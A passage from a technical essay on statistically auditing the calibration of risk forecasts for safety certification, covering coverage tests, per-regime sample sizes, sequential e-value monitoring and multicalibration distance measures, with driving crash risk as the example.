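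The KS threshold is also the same at every level, which makes the test weak at the high levels that matter most for safety. Even with no tolerance, a model can pass with 27 of 365 outcomes outside its 99 percent intervals, although a calibrated model would be expected to have fewer than four. A test that counts misses only at the 99 percent level would reject the model at eight misses, with a false alarm rate of about 3 percent. If a safety claim depends on the 99 percent interval, the auditor should test that interval directly.

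Whether Valentin's temperature forecasts for 2016 passed depended on the test and the tolerance. With no tolerance, they passed the one-sided KS test but failed the Bonferroni-corrected counts, mostly because of high coverage levels. They passed the counts with a tolerance of 0.02.

### Bias towards harm

The same forecasts failed a two-sided KS test on the unfolded PIT values (p = 0.001). Valentin blames a bias in the forecast mean and argues that a safety engineer can accept it, because the intervals are wide enough. But the average forecast was within about a tenth of a degree of the average temperature, and the typical predicted standard deviation was 3.2 degrees. A constant shift that small can't explain the failure, so skewed errors are a more likely cause.

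Valentin's description of the one-sided folded test as "effectively blind to bias" is true only of small biases. Suppose the gap between two cars is on average half a predicted standard deviation smaller than forecast, and the predicted spread is correct. The largest shortfall in coverage is then 5.8 percentage points, just below the threshold for 365 cases, so the model will often pass. With a bias of one standard deviation, the shortfall is 21 points and the model will almost certainly fail.

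The smaller bias can still be dangerous, because the actual gap will fall below the forecast's first percentile 3.4 percent of the time, more than three times as often as it should. Wider intervals can hide a larger bias. If a 90 percent interval has exactly the right coverage but all its misses fall below the lower limit, the actual gap will be smaller than that limit 10 percent of the time instead of 5.

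When harm lies in one direction, the auditor can test that side alone. If small gaps are dangerous, the model should pass only if

share of PIT values at or below u ≤ u + √(ln(1/α)/(2N)), for every u.

A bias of half a standard deviation now produces an excess of up to 20 percentage points, which is easy to detect with 365 cases. One-sided intervals work the same way, and *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) lists them as an alternative to central intervals.

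### Bins by predicted uncertainty

None of these tests can detect errors that cancel out across cases. To find some of these errors, Valentin sorts the forecasts by predicted variance, divides them into three to ten bins and repeats the test in each bin. The bins share no cases, so the Bonferroni correction is close to exact.

The earlier model's 90 percent intervals contain 99 percent of outcomes when the forecast is wide and 81 percent when it is narrow. These errors cancel, so its overall coverage is correct and it will almost always pass a single test on 200 cases. Testing the 100 narrow forecasts separately, and rejecting the model if 17 or more miss, will detect the problem about three times in four. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) reports a real case of such errors cancelling, in a recalibrated regression model for data on perovskites, a family of crystals.

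Valentin's temperature forecasts passed in all three variance bins. But each bin held only about 122 cases, and a one-sided KS test on that many cases has a threshold of 11 percentage points, so the passes are weak evidence against moderate errors.

### The same test inside physical regimes

Binning by variance can't separate wet roads from dry ones if the model predicts the same variance for both. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (Pernot, 2023) shows how much this can matter, using a model that predicts the energies of 13,885 molecules. Dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation gives a z-score, and the average squared z-score should be 1. Across all the molecules, it was 0.96. Pernot then divided the molecules into 100 bins in three ways and checked how often a 95 percent confidence interval for a bin's average squared z-score contained 1.

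| Molecules sorted by | Bins consistent with calibration |
|---|---|
| Predicted uncertainty | 86% |
| Molecular mass | 60% |
| Share of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen | 62% |

If the model were calibrated in every bin, the figure would be about 95 percent. When the bins were grouped by mass, most of the failures were among light molecules, where the predicted uncertainties were about 1.4 times too large. That error is cautious, so a one-sided test would accept it. Pernot recommends at least 100 cases per bin, and 1,000 if the errors have heavy tails.

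Valentin's thesis applies the test to a system that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images, with regimes such as daytime and dusk. The thesis also gives a toy example of a model that ignores its input, like the climatological forecaster described earlier. The model looks almost perfectly calibrated overall, but its 90 percent intervals contain only 63 percent of outcomes for one rare input.

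The thesis requires observed coverage of at least 0.9λ at each level λ. In simulations, a perfect model failed this test 64 percent of the time with 100 cases, 31 percent with 1,000 and 2 percent with 10,000. To allow for bad luck, the thesis rejects a model only if a perfect one would be very unlikely to fail as many tests. At the suggested settings, a model can fail two of ten tests and still be certified. This rule is unsuitable for a safety claim about each regime, because one of the two failures could be on wet roads with a blocked view.

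### How many cases does a regime need?

For a yes/no harm, the auditor can compare the number of harms in the regime with a binomial distribution. Suppose the driving model forecasts a crash risk of 0.0245 for each of 20 wet-occluded manoeuvres, so the expected number of crashes is about 0.5. If the auditor rejects the forecast when three or more crashes occur, the false alarm rate is about 1 percent. If the true risk is 0.20, the test has a 79 percent chance of detecting the error.

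Smaller errors take far more data to detect. If the true risk is twice the forecast, a test with 20 cases will detect the error only 7 percent of the time, and detecting it 80 percent of the time takes about 500 cases. Passing a test with 20 cases is also weak evidence of safety, because even if none of them ends in a crash, the true risk could be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

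When failures are rare, the auditor usually has to set an upper limit on their rate from a sample that contains none. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n at 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 failure-free cases inside the regime.

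| Question | Cases in the regime | Total if the regime is 5% of cases | Total if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the risk 20% instead of 2.45%? | 20 | 400 | 20,000 |
| Is the risk 4.9% instead of 2.45%? | 500 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Is the risk below 1 in 10,000? | 30,000 | 600,000 | 30 million |

The last row assumes that no failure occurs. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, the chance of no failures in 30,000 cases is 22 percent. After one failure, the auditor needs about 47,000 cases to support the same limit. If the model predicts a much lower risk, such as one in a million, 30,000 cases without a failure don't confirm that forecast, because they are also consistent with a risk 100 times as high.

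These numbers assume independent cases. Twenty video frames from one approach to a junction are closer to one case than to 20.

### Correcting for many regimes

As with searches for unlisted regimes, testing more regimes requires stronger evidence from each. If an auditor applies the 20-case test to 30 regimes, requiring four crashes instead of three keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 4 percent, but the chance of detecting a true risk of 20 percent falls from 79 to 59 percent. A clean record also gives a looser limit. For limits that hold in 100 regimes at once with 95 percent confidence, 3/n becomes 7.6/n, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 76,000 cases in each regime.

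How strict the correction should be depends on the purpose of the audit. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish certifying a violation from screening for one. Their certification test declares a violation only if a lower confidence limit for a group's error exceeds the stated tolerance. Their screening tests accept more false alarms near the tolerance to miss fewer violations. For groups that don't overlap, they combine the certification test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the method described earlier for limiting the share of false flags. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also controls this share when it flags individual groups.

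To approve a car, a verifier needs the upper confidence limit on the understatement of risk to be below the tolerance. Neither kind of test is enough to show this.

When regimes overlap, the Bonferroni correction remains valid but can be much too strict. "Wet" and "wet with rain falling" may contain almost the same cases, yet the correction counts them as two separate chances of a false alarm. The bootstrap of Cherian and Candès accounts for the overlap because it redraws whole cases. If a redrawn sample contains more crashes in the rain, the error changes in both regimes together, so including the second regime hardly affects the largest error.

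### Testing while the system runs

An ordinary test requires the auditor to fix the number of cases in advance, because checking after every case and stopping at the first bad result would produce too many false alarms. Valentin avoids these false alarms with e-values, which are scores whose average is at most 1 if the model is calibrated.

The monitor could test the wet-occluded forecast of 0.0245 against an alternative risk of 0.20, using a score that starts at 1 and triggers an alarm at 20. It would multiply the score by 0.20/0.0245 = 8.2 after each crash and by 0.80/0.9755 = 0.82 after each safe manoeuvre. If the forecast is correct, the chance that the alarm ever sounds is at most 5 percent. If the true risk is 0.20, the alarm sounds after about 15 cases on average.

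Valentin tried such a monitor on a simulated robot that ignored a steady drift when estimating its position. Each drift level had 20 runs of 500 steps. The monitor raised no alarms at half the baseline drift, three at the baseline and nine at twice the baseline. It missed the problem in more than half of the runs at the largest drift.

Scores from several regimes can be averaged even if the regimes overlap, and Valentin says that this needs no correction for multiple tests. But averaging makes a single miscalibrated regime harder to detect, much as a correction would. With 100 regimes, that regime's score has to reach 2,000 to bring the average to 20 if the other scores are zero.

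### Targeted sampling

An auditor can seek out rare conditions instead of waiting for them. Test drivers can go out in the rain and look for junctions with a blocked view, which could yield 20 wet-occluded manoeuvres much sooner than recording 400 ordinary ones. This is legitimate because calibration within a regime depends only on how often harm occurs inside it, which doesn't change when the regime becomes more common in the sample.

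A regime's average crash risk changes if the mix of cases inside the regime changes. Suppose half of all wet-occluded manoeuvres are slow, with a 5 percent crash risk, and half are fast, with a 35 percent risk. The average is 20 percent. If test drivers only drive slowly, they will measure a 5 percent risk, and a model that forecasts 5 percent for the whole regime will pass. The auditor has to sample speeds, junctions and times of day in their usual proportions, or reweight the results to match them. If the safety claim is about a planned policy, the right proportions are those the policy will produce.

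The extra cases also need to be weighted down in an overall calibration check. If half of the sample is wet-occluded but only 5 percent of real manoeuvres are, each wet-occluded case should get a tenth of the weight it would have in an unweighted check.

### What simulation can supply

A simulator can produce 30,000 wet-occluded manoeuvres without endangering anyone. It can also repeat exactly the same state many times, which is impossible in the real world, so engineers can estimate the simulator's own probability of harm at that state. This helps them find regimes where the world model's predictions differ from the simulator's results.

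However, such a test measures calibration against the simulator. If the simulator's crash probability in the regime could be wrong by one percentage point, engineers cannot show that the real risk is below 1 in 10,000, however many cases they simulate. They also have to check the simulator inside the regime. Doing so with crash counts alone takes as many real cases as testing the world model directly. Measuring the simulator's components, such as tyre grip and sensor noise, can reduce the number of real cases needed, but only if the simulator combines them correctly.

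### Can one number measure multicalibration?

Developers who compare models often want a single measure of error across all regimes. The worst error in any regime is an obvious choice, but it tends to come from a tiny regime with an unlucky sample. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, therefore weight each regime's error by how precisely the data can measure it:

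1. Sort the n_k cases in regime k by forecast. Find the range of forecasts over which the differences between outcome and forecast have the largest total, ignoring its sign, and divide that total by n_k. The result is D_k.
2. Calculate σ_k = √(Σ f(x)(1 − f(x)))/n_k, the standard deviation that the regime's average error would have by chance if the forecasts were correct.
3. Report M = max over k of D_k · σ₀/σ_k, where σ₀ is the same quantity for all cases together.

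Guy and colleagues tested the measure on a model that predicts which Californian households own a tablet computer, using up to 1,000 automatically generated groups. Isotonic regression reduced the error over all households from 0.057 to 0.004, about what chance would produce. M fell only to 0.017, so some groups were still miscalibrated. The unweighted maximum rose from 0.41 to 0.53, which would wrongly suggest that recalibration made the model worse.

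The weighting makes M a poor measure of danger in rare regimes. If forecasts are similar everywhere, σ₀/σ_k is roughly the square root of the regime's share of cases. The constant crash forecast is 17.55 percentage points too low on wet roads with a blocked view, which contributes 0.1755 × √0.05 = 0.039. If the regime contained one manoeuvre in 2,000, the same error would contribute only 0.004, less than an error of half a percentage point over all manoeuvres would. Tax and colleagues use essentially this measure, so the improvements they report for MCGrad may not reflect what happened in the smallest groups.

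### Which distances can an audit measure?

Another approach is to measure how far the predictions would have to move to become multicalibrated. Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* that no finite sample is enough to measure this distance in general.

Their example has three equally common cases with true probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 + a. The first regime contains cases one and two, and the second contains cases two and three. The model predicts 0.5 for all three. If a = 0, the average outcome is 0.5 in both regimes, so the model is perfectly multicalibrated and the distance is zero.

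If a is even slightly above zero, the average in the second regime becomes 0.5 + a/2. A predictor calibrated in the first regime must assign either 0.5 to both cases or the true probability to each. To be calibrated in the second, it must assign either 0.5 + a/2 to both cases or the true probability to each. Case two belongs to both regimes and can have only one prediction, so only the true probabilities satisfy both. The distance jumps from zero to more than 0.3, but no finite sample can reliably distinguish a = 0 from an arbitrarily small positive a.

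The distance to calibration in the worst regime, weighted by the regime's mass, avoids this jump. With a = 0.1, it is only 0.033, while the nearest multicalibrated predictor is 0.333 away, so it is a poor guide to how much repair a model needs. But it is the relevant measure for a verifier who only needs the average forecast in each listed regime to be nearly right.

Derhake and colleagues' third measure also requires calibration in every intersection of the regimes. This divides the cases into separate cells, and the total distance is the mass-weighted average of the distances within the cells. In the example, each case becomes its own cell, so the distance is already 0.3 when a = 0 and changes smoothly from there.

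An audit can estimate this measure if there are few cells and none is too rare, but the proven limits are loose. With four cells and an estimate of 0.0025, the true distance could be as high as 0.4, even without sampling error. Many regimes can create far too many cells to audit this way. If 40 yes/no features define about a trillion equally common cells, an auditor needs about a million cases before any cell is likely to appear twice. Until one does, an auditor testing a model that always predicts 0.5 can't tell whether every cell has a true probability of 0.5 or half the cells always lead to harm and the other half never do.
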